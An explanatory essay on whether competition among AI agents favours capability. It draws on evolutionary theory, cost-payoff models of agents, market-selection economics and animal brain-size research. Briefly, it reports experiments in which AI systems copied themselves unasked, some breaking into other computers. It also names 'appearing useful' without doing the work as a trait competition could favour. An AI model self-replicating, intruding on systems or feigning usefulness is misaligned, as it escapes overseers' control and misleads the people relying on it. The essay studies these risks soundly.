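# Does competition among AI agents select for capability, or for something else?

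## What does it mean for AI agents to be under selection?

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task, such as fixing software or planning a trip, in many steps, choosing each step based on the last. Most agents today run on a language model, which is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by training on enormous amounts of text. Ordinary software around the model provides tools, a memory and a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone with the hardware can run, change and share.

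Models, agents and companies compete for users, money and computing power. People keep and copy some of them and drop others, and over a few years this changes which kinds of AI exist. Biologists call this kind of process selection. Variants that do better in an environment leave more copies than variants that do worse. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines and predicted that they would one day hold supremacy over the world. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* points out that many early forecasts relied on the mistaken idea that evolution progresses towards ever greater perfection and intelligence. Competition among AI systems won't necessarily produce the most capable ones, because the outcome depends on which traits lead to more copies.

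### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together suffice for natural selection: individuals in a population differ (variation), some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits responsible for those different rates (heredity). His 1985 version dropped the reference to phenotypes, an organism's observable body and behaviour, so the conditions are not limited to living things. Boudry and Friederich show that ordinary product markets meet them. Products vary, new ones descend from older ones, and some product lines flourish while others go extinct, depending on what people buy.

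*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies each of the conditions for natural selection to AI. AI systems vary, since many models exist and users adapt them to different jobs. They differ in fitness because businesses adopt some and ignore others. They also inherit traits. A developer can copy a model's file exactly, fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose), or use its outputs to train another model (distillation), and each method passes on a great deal. Hendrycks argues that even models trained from scratch inherit from earlier ones, because companies reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. The theory requires only that each version resemble the one before, not that it be an exact copy.

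*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Its eighteen direct children were five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantizations, which are copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Across the site, models from the same family had more similar public descriptions (licence, language, task and so on) than random pairs did. This is evidence of heredity in how people label and package models, but only indirect evidence of heredity in how the models behave.

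Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than parent and child, unlike what we would expect in biology. If changes were rare and random, a model should be more like its parent than its siblings. Laufer and colleagues conclude that models change quickly and in a consistent direction, for instance from supporting many languages towards supporting only English.

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a population can meet them while barely resembling a population of wild animals. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate, changes are small, and traits pass only from parent to offspring. AI departs from these cases in several ways. Engineers make large changes with some idea of what they will do, and good techniques soon spread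 from one company to its rivals. The further AI departs from the clearest cases, the less biological theory predicts by itself, and the more one has to know about the people who design and choose the systems.

### What gets copied

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) argues that selection acts on finished models and their lineages, where a lineage is a model together with everything that people copy or develop from it. Training is different because it adjusts one model's weights step by step, and so resembles the development of one organism. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also compare training to development, but they count it as a selection pressure too. The narrower usage, which excludes training, is better for asking what competition does, since a model can be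 trained without any rivals.

Even in the narrower usage there are at least four candidates, and copying, survival and death mean something different for each.

| What varies | Copying | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone installs the file on more machines, fine-tunes it, or distils it into a successor | Somebody still runs the model or builds on it | The owner retires the model and nobody else runs it |
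| System prompts and the software around a model | Developers reuse the text or code in another agent | The prompt or code stays in use, perhaps with a new model underneath | Developers delete or replace it |
| Developers' design habits | Another team takes up the architecture, data mix or training method | Teams go on working that way | Teams abandon the method |
| Companies | The firm grows, rivals imitate it, or its staff found new firms | The firm can still pay for staff and computing power | The firm fails, or gives up AI |

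A model can inherit weights from more than one parent model. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes a line of work that uses evolutionary search to look for good ways to merge existing models into new ones.

Prompts and surrounding software can change much faster than weights, because rewriting a page of instructions takes almost no work compared with a training run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, a program picks an agent from an archive and has a language model write a new version of its code. The program then tests the new version on programming problems, and success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. An agent may also revise itself while it works. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites a system that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. The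 paper also counts prompts, memories, tools and adapters (small add-on files of weights) among the things an agent can pass on, so two agents with identical weights can belong to different lineages.

Design habits spread from one laboratory to another without anyone handing over a model. Dalla Riva gives as examples training on human feedback and attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. Companies are the most awkward of the four cases because they grow and shrink but have no clear moment of reproduction. Boudry and Friederich class such growth as a marginal case of natural selection.

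These units can have opposite fates in the same contest. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. But Microsoft survived, and its next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. A retired AI model can similarly pass on traits to later models, through distillation or through the habits of the people who built it.

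### Fitness is not capability

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Its fitness is the rate at which people or other programs keep and copy it. Hendrycks defines fitness as how much an AI system propagates, and adds that both useful and harmful traits can increase it.

Downloads and number of offspring are both reasonable measures of a model's fitness, but on Hugging Face they rank different models first. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model was a filter that only detects explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. Both measures are imperfect, because one firm's servers may download the same file many times and a model can have a thousand children that nobody uses.

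Some theoretical work assumes there is no such gap. In Dalla Riva's mapping from biology to AI, fitness is performance on a broad set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. That is a fair simplification for a study of how models come to represent the world, but it can't settle whether competition favours capability, because it assumes that it does.

An equation due to the geneticist George Price, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical form of Lewontin's conditions, makes the relation exact. Let z be a system's capability, w its fitness (the number of copies it leaves in the next period), and d the change in capability that happens during copying. With Z and W for the averages of z and w over the whole population,

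change in Z = Cov(w, z) / W + average of (w × d) / W

The first term is selection. It is positive only if more capable systems tend to leave more copies. Suppose two models are equally common and score 80 and 60 on some test, for an average of 70. If each copy of the stronger model leads to one copy next year and each copy of the weaker model leads to three, the covariance between score and fitness is −10 and average fitness is 2, so the average score drops by 10/2 = 5, to 65. If the two rates were swapped and the models' scores stayed the same, the average would rise to 75.

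The second term covers any change between parent and offspring. This change is often small in biology, where mutations are rare and undirected, but it can be very large in AI, because engineers try to make each version better than the last. Average capability could therefore rise for years even if buyers' choices favoured less capable models. The steady improvement of AI models does not by itself show that selection favours capability.

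Fitness may also depend little on a system's own qualities. For years Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. A model preinstalled on a popular phone would have a similar advantage, regardless of its capabilities.

### Competition without selection

Hammond and colleagues note that selection pressure is different from competitive pressure, which can exist where no adaptation is possible. If twenty agents bid against each other for the same contracts in a tournament, the competition may be fierce, but there has been no selection if the organisers run the same agents next month, unchanged and in the same numbers. Selection begins when the results alter what exists afterwards, as when a client switches more work to the winner, a developer copies the winner's prompt, or the loser's owner shuts it down. Similarly, when one model beats another in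 a study of a game or negotiation, the win counts towards fitness only if somebody or something copies winners.

Selection can also happen without direct contests between models. If developers keep building on English-only models because their customers read English, multilingual models will become less common, even if they were never tested against the English-only ones.

### Breeders and ecosystems

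*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, describes two scenarios for selection among AI systems. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, whatever spreads there counts as successful, and people gradually lose control. Boudry and Friederich had earlier made much the same distinction in terms of farming, where an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and goes feral when it escapes that control. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

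Humans can also have partial control over evolution. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) classifies evolving robots by whether humans help with selection and whether humans help with reproduction, giving four types instead of two. House cats are a mixed case, since people feed them but most choose their own mates.

Private models from the large companies are close to the breeder end because staff decide which models to train, release and retire. People also chose the programming tests that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have to pass, although that system looks wilder. The two camps disagree about open-weight models, which are harder to place. Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argue that cheap copying by many users, hobbyists and competitors looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection happens in stages. For example,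 a company may select for docility, and a platform may later select for whatever holds users' attention. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as when countless farmers with no common plan produced medieval crop varieties that nobody calls wild.

Boudry seems right that people currently control the copying of AI systems, but very few of them are choosing the direction in which those systems develop. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, where a breeder aims at a trait, from unconscious selection, where people keep the animals they like and the breed changes without anyone intending it. Much of the AI market looks like unconscious selection. A business that renews one subscription and cancels another is trying to get its invoices processed, and has no view on what AI should become.

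Copying that no person approves would move AI towards the other end. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and in some cases broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this behaviour is not yet a product of evolution. A system that copies itself once in a test has no lineage until the copies persist, vary and differ in success. Rana and Singh want regulators to check for these properties, and for access to outside resources such as rented computers.

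### The candidates

Five traits might raise an AI agent's fitness under these conditions. The first and most obvious is maximal capability, best represented by frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. The second is low cost. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of copies, but inference costs money at every use. The third is narrowness, which means doing only a small range of tasks, as the image filter on Hugging Face does.

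Goal stability is an agent's tendency to keep the same goals over time, across versions and under pressure to change. Whether selection favours it probably depends on who is selecting, and the question is related to Hendrycks's disputed claim that competition will produce selfish AI. The last trait that selection might favour is skill at appearing useful. Buyers can only copy what they believe works, so an agent that convinces them without doing the job may spread as fast as one that does it.

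An agent can have several of these traits at once, and some may be correlated. If the cheapest agents are usually also the narrowest, buyers who care only about price will fill the market with narrow agents, and we won't be able to tell from sales figures alone whether they chose those agents for their price or their narrowness.

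## When does extra capability pay for its cost?

A more capable AI agent usually costs more to run, so competition favours it only where the extra successes are worth the extra money. Suppose an agent attempts a task and succeeds with probability p. Its user gains V dollars from a success, loses L dollars from a failure (a wrong refund, say, or a damaged database) and pays k dollars for the attempt either way. The average payoff per attempt is

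pV − (1 − p)L − k

Agent A is capable and expensive, with p = 0.95 and k = $1. Agent B is cheaper but less capable, with p = 0.80 and k = $0.10. A's payoff minus B's is 0.15(V + L) − 0.90, which is positive only if V + L exceeds $6. V and L are added because a user whose agent fails suffers the damage and also misses out on the value of a success.

| Task | A's payoff | B's payoff | Better choice |
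|---|---|---|---|
| V = $2, L = $1 | $0.85 | $1.30 | B |
| V = $20, L = $10 | $17.50 | $13.90 | A |
| V = $2, L = $10 | $0.40 | −$0.50 | A, since B loses money |
| V = $1, L = $20 | −$1.05 | −$3.30 | Neither |

For any two agents, the break-even stake is the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate. What matters is that A costs 90 cents more than B, not that it costs ten times as much. If both prices fell by 90%, the break-even stake would drop from $6 to 60 cents. If B's success rate rose to 0.90 instead, the stake would rise to $18. Cheaper computing therefore helps the more capable agent, while progress among cheap agents hurts it. Long tasks can widen the gap in success rates, because early failures compound.

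Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, applied nearly the same model to real systems. Their "price of error", the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake, corresponds to V + L. They tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If waiting cost nothing, they were still the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20, according to the detailed results (the abstract says $0.01). With waiting priced at up to $5 a minute, the break-even point was about $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available, because errors will cost them far more than inference.

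That advice fits hard questions, where the gap in success rates is wide. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) also compared models on easy tasks, and assumed that a human expert would do the task wherever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost about $0.00005 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, roughly 400 times as much. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, a correct answer cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with another reasoning model, o3-mini. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the dollar figures are dated, but the formula predicts this reversal between easy and hard tasks.

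Inference is also only part of k. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models the use of language models in security operations. It counts the time staff spend checking a model's output, and finds adoption unprofitable for most configurations at current prices. Accuracy is worth much more if it lets a company stop checking. When uncertainty is low, the most accurate models can justify an upfront investment of about 10% of existing operating costs without full autonomy, and 80–90% with it. Some failures can't sensibly be priced. *RADE* (2026) also subtracts inference and failure costs from the value delivered, but it treats exposure of private data as a limit, so an agent that breaches it is ruled out however cheap it is.

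### Trying again

B can also compete by trying again. Erol and colleagues measure cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer, as k/p. By that measure, A costs $1.05 and B costs 12.5 cents. If failures do no harm and the user can recognise them for free, B is the better choice however valuable the task is. Two attempts would give it a 96% chance of success, slightly better than A's.

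Zellinger and Thomson object that k/p treats repeated attempts at one question as independent, although a model that gets a question wrong may well get it wrong again. An 80% success rate could mean that B solves every task four times out of five, or that it always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth. Retrying eventually solves every task in the first case but is useless in the second. The economic case for a capable agent is therefore strongest where errors are hard to spot, harmful, or likely to recur.

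*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol was cheapest per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, against 47.5 cents for Claude Opus 5. When cost was divided instead by the number of tasks a model completed in all twenty trials, GPT-5.4 came first, GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second, and GPT-5.6-sol fell to third. A buyer who can discard failed attempts would therefore copy a different model from one who needs every attempt to work.

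Users can also make an agent more reliable without changing the model. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested extra planning and checking software around agents, and found that on average this software covered its added inference cost at every failure cost considered. The calculation leaves out the labour of writing and maintaining the software, which could easily be the larger expense.

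### When cheap and expensive agents coexist

To get from payoffs to selection, let x be the share of all running copies that are copies of A, and suppose people add copies of each type in proportion to what a copy earns. If a copy of A earns a and a copy of B earns b, the share changes according to the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − b)

The sign of a − b determines which type spreads. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when either type is rare, because there are then few copies to multiply or few to displace. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses a version for separate generations, in which a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness.

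If all tasks are alike, A takes over completely when V + L is above $6, and B does when it is below. Variety among tasks doesn't prevent this by itself. Suppose half of all tasks have a stake of $2 and half a stake of $20, and every agent receives a random mixture. The average stake is $11, so A displaces B, even though B is the better choice for the $2 tasks.

Both types persist if users send each task to the agent that suits it. Suppose one task in ten is worth $20, the rest are worth $2, and failures do no damage. A earns $18 on each valuable task and B earns $1.50 on each cheap one. Per task arriving, A's copies have 0.1 × 18 = $1.80 to share among themselves, and B's copies have 0.9 × 1.50 = $1.35. With the number of copies held equal to the number of tasks, a = 1.80/x and b = 1.35/(1 − x), and the replicator equation becomes

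dx/dt = 1.80(1 − x) − 1.35x

This is zero at x = 1.80/3.15, or about 57%. Above that share, A's copies each have too little valuable work and earn less than B's, while below it they earn more. The population therefore returns to 57% as long as a few copies of each type remain. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type does better when it is rare. In this market A performs only a tenth of the tasks but generates 57% of the total payoff, so which type is ahead depends on whether we measure tasks or payoff.

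Sorting tasks correctly is the hard part. One method is a cascade, where a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if its confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson found that the large model alone usually beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents and waiting was free. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which remained better in most scenarios, including ones where a mistake cost as much as $10,000. That model was weak alone but unusually good at detecting its own errors. Users who build cascades therefore have a reason to keep a model that is worse at the task but better at judging when to pass it on.

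### What selection does to average capability

The Price equation, given earlier, follows from two steps. Selection multiplies each agent's weight in the population by w/W, its fitness divided by the average fitness. Copying then changes the agent's capability from z to z + d. The new average capability is therefore the average of (w/W)(z + d). Subtracting the old average, Z, leaves a selection term and a copying term. The selection term is Cov(w, z)/W, where Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus W × Z. The copying term is the average of (w/W)d, which weights each change in proportion to the number of copies that carry it.

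In a population that is half A and half B, the average success rate is 87.5%. The success rate p is the measure of capability here, and fitness equals payoff. On tasks with V = $2 and L = $1, A's fitness is 0.85 and B's is 1.30, so the covariance between p and fitness is −0.017 and the average success rate falls to 85.9%. On tasks with V = $20 and L = $10, the average rises to 88.4%. The agents are the same in both cases, so the stakes alone determine the sign of the covariance. If engineers also add two percentage points to each agent's success rate whenever they copy it, the average on the low-stakes tasks rises to 87.9%, which hides the 1.6 points lost to selection.

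Selection does reliably raise fitness if copies are exact. Harris shows this by putting w in place of z. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem. Inexact copying removes the guarantee. When copying introduces large random changes, a moderately fit type whose altered copies still work can beat a fitter type whose altered copies mostly fail. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

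Harris extends the mathematics to AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each gets. Fitness need not rise, because an AI could keep designing worse successors indefinitely. But it converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. Even then, the people allocating computing power decide what counts as fitness, and they may not be rewarding capability.

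### Prizes for rank

So far, A has earned something for every extra success. Many contests reward rank instead. For example, a company might try several agents and give the whole contract to the best scorer. Economists call a market winner-take-most when small differences in performance lead to very large differences in reward.

Suppose A and B compete for a single prize, with the same costs as before. On one task, A succeeds alone 19% of the time and B succeeds alone 4% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties. A is therefore 15 percentage points more likely to win, so it does better than B if the prize exceeds $6, the same break-even as before. If the prize instead goes to the higher scorer over 100 tasks, A will win more than 99.9% of the time. Its running costs are $90 higher than B's, so it does better with any prize above about $90, or 90 cents a task.

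In a long enough contest, an agent with a tiny lead in success rate can win almost every time. If B succeeded 94% of the time instead of 80%, A would still outscore it in about 99.9% of contests of 10,000 tasks. But for a user paying task by task, that one-point lead would be worth 90 cents only if each task had more than $90 at stake. Rewarding agents by rank can therefore encourage improvements in capability that few individual users need.

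It does the same for any other quality that buyers rank. If they rank agents by value for money, B takes the entire market for small tasks, and a slightly cheaper rival can then take it from B. Rank also doesn't measure absolute quality. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared business to a race in which the fastest runner gets the award "even if all the competitors loaf". If every agent improves by the same amount, no agent's chance of winning changes, although everyone may be paying more.

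Short contests with many entrants reward luck. Suppose A faces fifty independent rivals, each as good as B, on a test of twenty tasks. A gets a perfect score 36% of the time, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the fifty does. Anyone who copies only the top scorer will often copy a lucky mediocre agent. (Opponents that can anticipate and exploit each other's choices raise separate questions of strategy.)

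### Do markets select the best?

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether only the best firms survive competition. Alchian argued that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. It has to do better than its actual rivals, and it may manage this by luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer might call the travellers who were still driving wise, though none of them had known where the petrol was. If the petrol were on another road, a different group would have kept going.

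Long survival doesn't prove skill either. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profits. He argued that firms that happen to act this way grow, while the others shrink unless outsiders supply them with resources. In a passage quoted by Evonomics, he compared firms to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he could calculate the angles by formula, because otherwise he wouldn't be an expert. If Friedman's argument carried over to AI, we could assume that the surviving agents were close to the best available for their users, whatever process had produced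 them.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, tested the argument mathematically. In their first model, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions, the profit-maximising firms drive out the rest. But as firms grow, their output changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable, so the market may cycle forever without reaching an efficient state. The argument is weaker in their second model, which adds outside investors. Investors with mistaken beliefs can keep badly run firms alive, and in some cases these investors get richer. An AI company with an uncompetitive model could survive in the same way, as long as its investors remain mistaken and have money to put in.

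Profit and survival can also conflict. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm that maximises expected profit for its owners pays out so much that its reserves never pass a certain level. A long enough run of losses will then bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve are the most likely to survive.

The clearest results concern traders. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that traders with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth if all traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible future event. Each trader gives up wealth in futures he considers impossible in exchange for more in the futures he expects, so only the accurate trader ends up owning claims on the future that happens.

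Accurate beliefs can quickly win a trader nearly all the wealth, but a small difference in spending can reverse the result. Suppose two traders bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this and the other believes the coin is fair, and each divides a stake between heads and tails according to those beliefs. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's typically grows by about 2% per toss, so after a few hundred tosses the accurate trader owns nearly everything. If the accurate trader spends 4% of wealth each round and the other spends only 1%, the accurate trader's relative wealth instead shrinks by about 1% per toss and eventually falls to almost nothing. The effect is the same whether the extra spending comes from impatience to consume or from running an expensive forecasting model.

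Incomplete markets can reverse the result without such an expense. If optimists push the price of an asset high enough, accurate traders may sensibly spend more now and save less, and so lose their place in the market. The 2007 survey also describes a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed ones survive alongside them. Market prices reveal part of what the informed traders know, so the uninformed ones get some of the benefit without paying. Something similar could happen among AI agents if cheap ones can copy what expensive ones find out.

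Even an efficient firm may fail if too few people want what it sells. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examined eleven American manufacturing products, including ready-mixed concrete and white bread, for which each plant's prices and quantities could be observed separately. Most earlier research had measured productivity by revenue, which combines how much a plant makes from its inputs with how much it can charge. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so the two partly offset each other. When the study separated them, it found that efficiency and demand each affected survival more than the earlier work had suggested. Selection acted on profitability, which depended only partly on physical productivity.

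In that study, new plants charged less than established ones, so revenue figures understated the new plants' efficiency. Measuring AI models by revenue risks the same error. A new developer that sells an equally good model at half the price would look half as productive by that measure.

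## What does a large brain cost an animal?

Biologists have long studied a version of the trade-off between capability and the resources it requires. A larger brain can help an animal learn, find food and avoid predators, but it also takes energy that the animal could use to grow or breed. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so most studies compare relative brain size, which is how large a brain is compared with what is expected for the animal's body size. This is only a rough measure of capability.

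### The running cost

An adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest. A chapter in *Fat Detection* (2010) puts the brain's share at 8–10% in other primates and 3–5% in other mammals. Gram for gram, brain tissue uses roughly 16 times as much energy as muscle. A human brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*.

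A brain's energy use also rises faster with size than a whole body's does. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that, across mammals, a brain's energy use is proportional to its volume raised to the power of about 0.85, compared with 0.75 for whole bodies. A brain 100 times larger therefore uses about 50 times as much energy, while a body 100 times larger uses about 32 times as much.

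An animal can't reduce its brain's energy use when food runs short. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) explains that the brain uses most of its energy for electrical signalling, especially at synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. Even a temporary interruption in the energy supply can damage the brain, so a starving body supplies its brain first and uses less energy elsewhere. The fuel the body makes from fat can meet only 60–70% of the brain's needs. An animal must therefore be able to feed its brain even in the worst month of the year, and habitats with long seasons of scarce food can favour smaller brains.

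An animal's brain uses energy every day, however often the animal needs it, whereas the user of an AI agent pays for each attempt. Whether a larger brain is worthwhile therefore also depends on how often the animal faces problems that a larger brain would help to solve.

### Growing a brain

The human brain takes its largest share of the body's energy in childhood. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined two kinds of brain scan to estimate the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, from birth to adulthood. At birth, this use was equivalent to 52.5% of resting energy use in boys and 59.8% in girls. The share peaked later in childhood, at about 66% in boys and 65% in girls. At its peak, the brain also used more than 43% of all the energy a child needs in a day, including energy for play and growth.

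Older estimates show the opposite pattern. Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, cite figures from 1986 of 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds. But brain size alone is a poor guide to energy use. Newborns have the largest brains relative to their bodies, while young children form many more synapses than they will keep, and these use a lot of energy until the brain prunes them. That makes the newer figures more plausible, although the data are thin. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* notes that few researchers have measured brain glucose in healthy children, because the procedures are invasive or involve radiation.

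Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children gain weight more slowly as the brain's demand rises, and faster again as it falls. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same pattern in 42 children aged up to 12, using blood flow to the brain, which tracks glucose use. Blood flow peaked at 5.6 years, shortly after body mass index reached its lowest point at 4.9 years. But children with unusually high blood flow for their age were no thinner than others. The study measured each child only once, so it can't rule out that brain demand and weight gain both change with age for separate reasons.

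Slow growth delays reproduction. Heldstab and colleagues report that large-brained mammals, birds, amphibians and fish tend to breed later and less often than their smaller-brained relatives. They often live longer, but this may not make up for the delay. Suppose a small-brained population doubles every two years, and a large-brained one triples every four years because more of its young survive. After ten years the first will be 32 times its original size and the second only about 16 times, even though the second grows more per generation.

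A brain also needs the most energy while it is growing, when a young animal can't yet forage well enough to supply it, because foraging takes the skills that a finished and practised brain provides. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this the bootstrapping problem. The problem gets worse as brains get larger. Every animal also has to spend this energy on its own brain, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it.

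Parents can solve the problem by supplying the energy through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food. Bird species whose chicks hatch helpless and need feeding have larger adult brains for their size than species whose chicks find their own food. In a study of 1,176 bird species, which van Schaik and colleagues cite, species whose parents provisioned their young for longer tended to have larger brains. Sharks and rays that give their young nourishment beyond the egg yolk also have larger brains for their size than those that don't, although this doesn't hold for species above 100 kg.

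The reliability of the help also seems to matter. Among mammals, relative brain size correlates more strongly with care from fathers than with care from other helpers, whose numbers and effort vary. Humans are an exception, according to the University of Zurich, since they can also count on other relatives and even non-relatives. This may explain how humans can have both very large brains and shorter gaps between births than other apes.

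### What gives way to a larger brain?

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how humans can fuel such a large brain. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet the two species seemed to use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body. Some other part of the human body therefore had to be using less. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that a richer, more easily digested diet allowed the gut to shrink and freed energy for the brain.

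Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on organ measurements from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They controlled for fat-free body weight because fat varies greatly and uses little energy, so comparisons based on total body weight, as in earlier work, could mislead. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, nor were any of their other energy-intensive organs smaller. Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, summarised the result as a typical trade-off in mammals between brain size and fat reserves.

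Fat takes little energy to maintain, but carrying it makes an animal slower, easier to catch and in need of more energy to move. Heldstab and colleagues interpret fat and brains as alternative protections against starvation, since an animal can live off its fat until food returns or use its intelligence to find something else to eat. Humans have plenty of both, perhaps because walking on two legs reduces the energy needed to carry extra weight.

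The starting premise has also weakened. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) found that, after adjusting for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas, and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference came from humans' higher resting metabolic rate. If humans have a larger energy budget, the extra energy the brain uses needn't have come from savings on the gut.

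Isler and van Schaik (2009), in *The Expensive Brain*, proposed a more general explanation, the expensive-brain hypothesis. An animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, by using less for something else (such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction), or both. Using less energy for the gut is then only one option. Diet is also part of the explanation. Across primates, relative brain size has a correlation of 0.63 with diet quality, which ranges from all leaves and stems at the lowest to all animal food at the highest.

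The hypothesis is so broad that it risks amounting only to the claim that the energy for a larger brain has to come from somewhere. It becomes informative when it predicts which animals will have larger brains. For example, it predicts that species with unreliable food or little parental help will have smaller brains even if they would benefit from being cleverer. Heldstab and colleagues emphasise another prediction, that skills which bring in more food will support larger brains more easily than other skills, because the extra food offsets the energy the brain uses. Social skills that bring in no food would have to improve survival or reproduction enough to make up for that energy.

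### Breeding guppies for brain size

Comparisons between species can't show what happens when brain size changes and little else does, so Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their collaborators bred guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains. They could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair breed at least twice before killing and measuring both parents. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of the 20–25% of pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and did the same for the pairs with the smallest. They selected three separate populations in each direction, each starting from a stock of 75 pairs.

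The two types differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations and by up to 14% after three, while adult body size stayed the same. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes the first learning test. Female fish saw a card with two symbols on one side of the tank and a card with four on the other, and found food only on the side with their assigned number. The researchers then removed the food and recorded which card each fish approached first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

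Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the test might not have measured learning ability. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food, or large-brained fish might have been hungrier. The large-brained fish might also have already preferred four symbols, or paid more attention to what they saw. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish ate during training, since it had no other source of food, and that a separate test found no difference in willingness to feed. Untrained fish from the same populations showed no significant difference in preference for four symbols. Selection had not enlarged the visual part of the brain more than other parts.

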